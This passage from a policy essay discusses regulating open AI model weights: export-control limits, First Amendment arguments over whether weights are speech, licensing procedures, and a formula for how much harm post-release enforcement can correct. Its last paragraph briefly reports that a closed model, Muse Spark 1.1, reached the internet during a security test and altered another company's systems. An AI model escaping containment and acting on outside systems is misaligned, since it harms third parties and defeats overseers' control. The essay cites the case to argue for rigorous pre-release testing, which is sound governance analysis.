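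The rule on remote computing has a similar weakness. The department had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had asked Congress to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

Even if a government's power to control exports were secure, it would not cover misuse inside the country. An article in Just Security makes this point, and adds that export controls on open models would force developers to check who is downloading them, which would end open access. Ending open access could be right for a model too dangerous to publish, but a government that wants this would do better to forbid publication directly, because a domestic attacker is as dangerous as a foreign one.

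### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech or publication before it happens. If weights are speech, a requirement to get approval before releasing them is a prior restraint.

The closest precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s, the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him 2–1 in 1999. The majority held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was a form of expression, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too little court supervision. The decision isn't binding because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case. The government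 then relaxed its rules.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. This argument is persuasive for most releases, because people don't read a model's weights to find out what its developer thinks. It is less clearly persuasive when a researcher publishes weights so that colleagues can examine how a model works.

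Others defend broader protection. One article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to count as "pure speech". A law restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive ideas from any source and on developers' right to make editorial choices when they train a model. Salib replies in the Washington University Law Review that a model's output is not protected speech if no protected speaker is communicating through it. He accepts weaker protection for tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

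Much of this argument is about what models write, which doesn't settle the constitutional status of the weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights may have some constitutional protection, but that this does not rule out safety laws in general. The design of the tier would then matter in court, because preventing a biological attack is surely a compelling reason for a rule and the dispute would be about whether the rule goes too far. A government could more easily defend a limit based on a modified-model test than a ban on every open model or every Chinese one.

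Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because a system with those protections is more likely to survive if a court later decides that weights are speech, and it gives developers a fair procedure even if the court decides they are not.

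The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in 1965, in a case about a Maryland board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to act within a short, fixed time and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case. That court then had to decide promptly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which finds that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, asks for much the same in an AI licence: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. It suggests the approval systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants as models.

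These protections conflict with two rules that make release approval safer. One treats a missed deadline as a temporary refusal, and the other makes the developer prove that its model is safe. A legislator could compromise by requiring the developer to hand over the model for testing and wait, say, 60 days. To block the release for longer, the regulator would have to get a court order by showing that the model, with its safeguards removed, exceeded a published limit. The court would need the power to extend the hold briefly while it decided. The regulator would have more work and could sometimes lose, but the developer would know in advance which test result would stop its release.

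### How large a mistake can be corrected later

The earlier formula also shows how much a regulator can leave until after release. If L is the highest acceptable score and q is the share of harm that later enforcement can prevent, enforcement can bring a model back within the limit only if its true score without safeguards is no higher than:

L ÷ (1 − q)

If L is 10 and q is two-thirds, a regulator could approve a model whose true score is 30 and still correct the mistake. The highest score at which it could do so falls to about 14 if q is 0.3 and about 11 if q is 0.1. Small models have a low q because they run on private machines, and q is also low for models that interest well-equipped attackers. A regulator has to test a model more thoroughly and settle its tier before release when control afterwards will be weaker.

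A regulator can block a release only if it has power over the developer. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in America would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. If the tests of K3 before its weight release had alarmed American officials, they could at most have asked Beijing to intervene and tried to keep the model off American sites and clouds from the first day. That would have been better than starting a month later, but it would have required Beijing's help and legal power over American hosts.

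They would have more options with an American company. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because an outside tester made a configuration error, and it altered another company's systems. By August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that the new model should go through the same rigorous tests. If it failed while Meta still had the only copy, a regulator with the power to refuse release could keep the weights private with one order to Meta.
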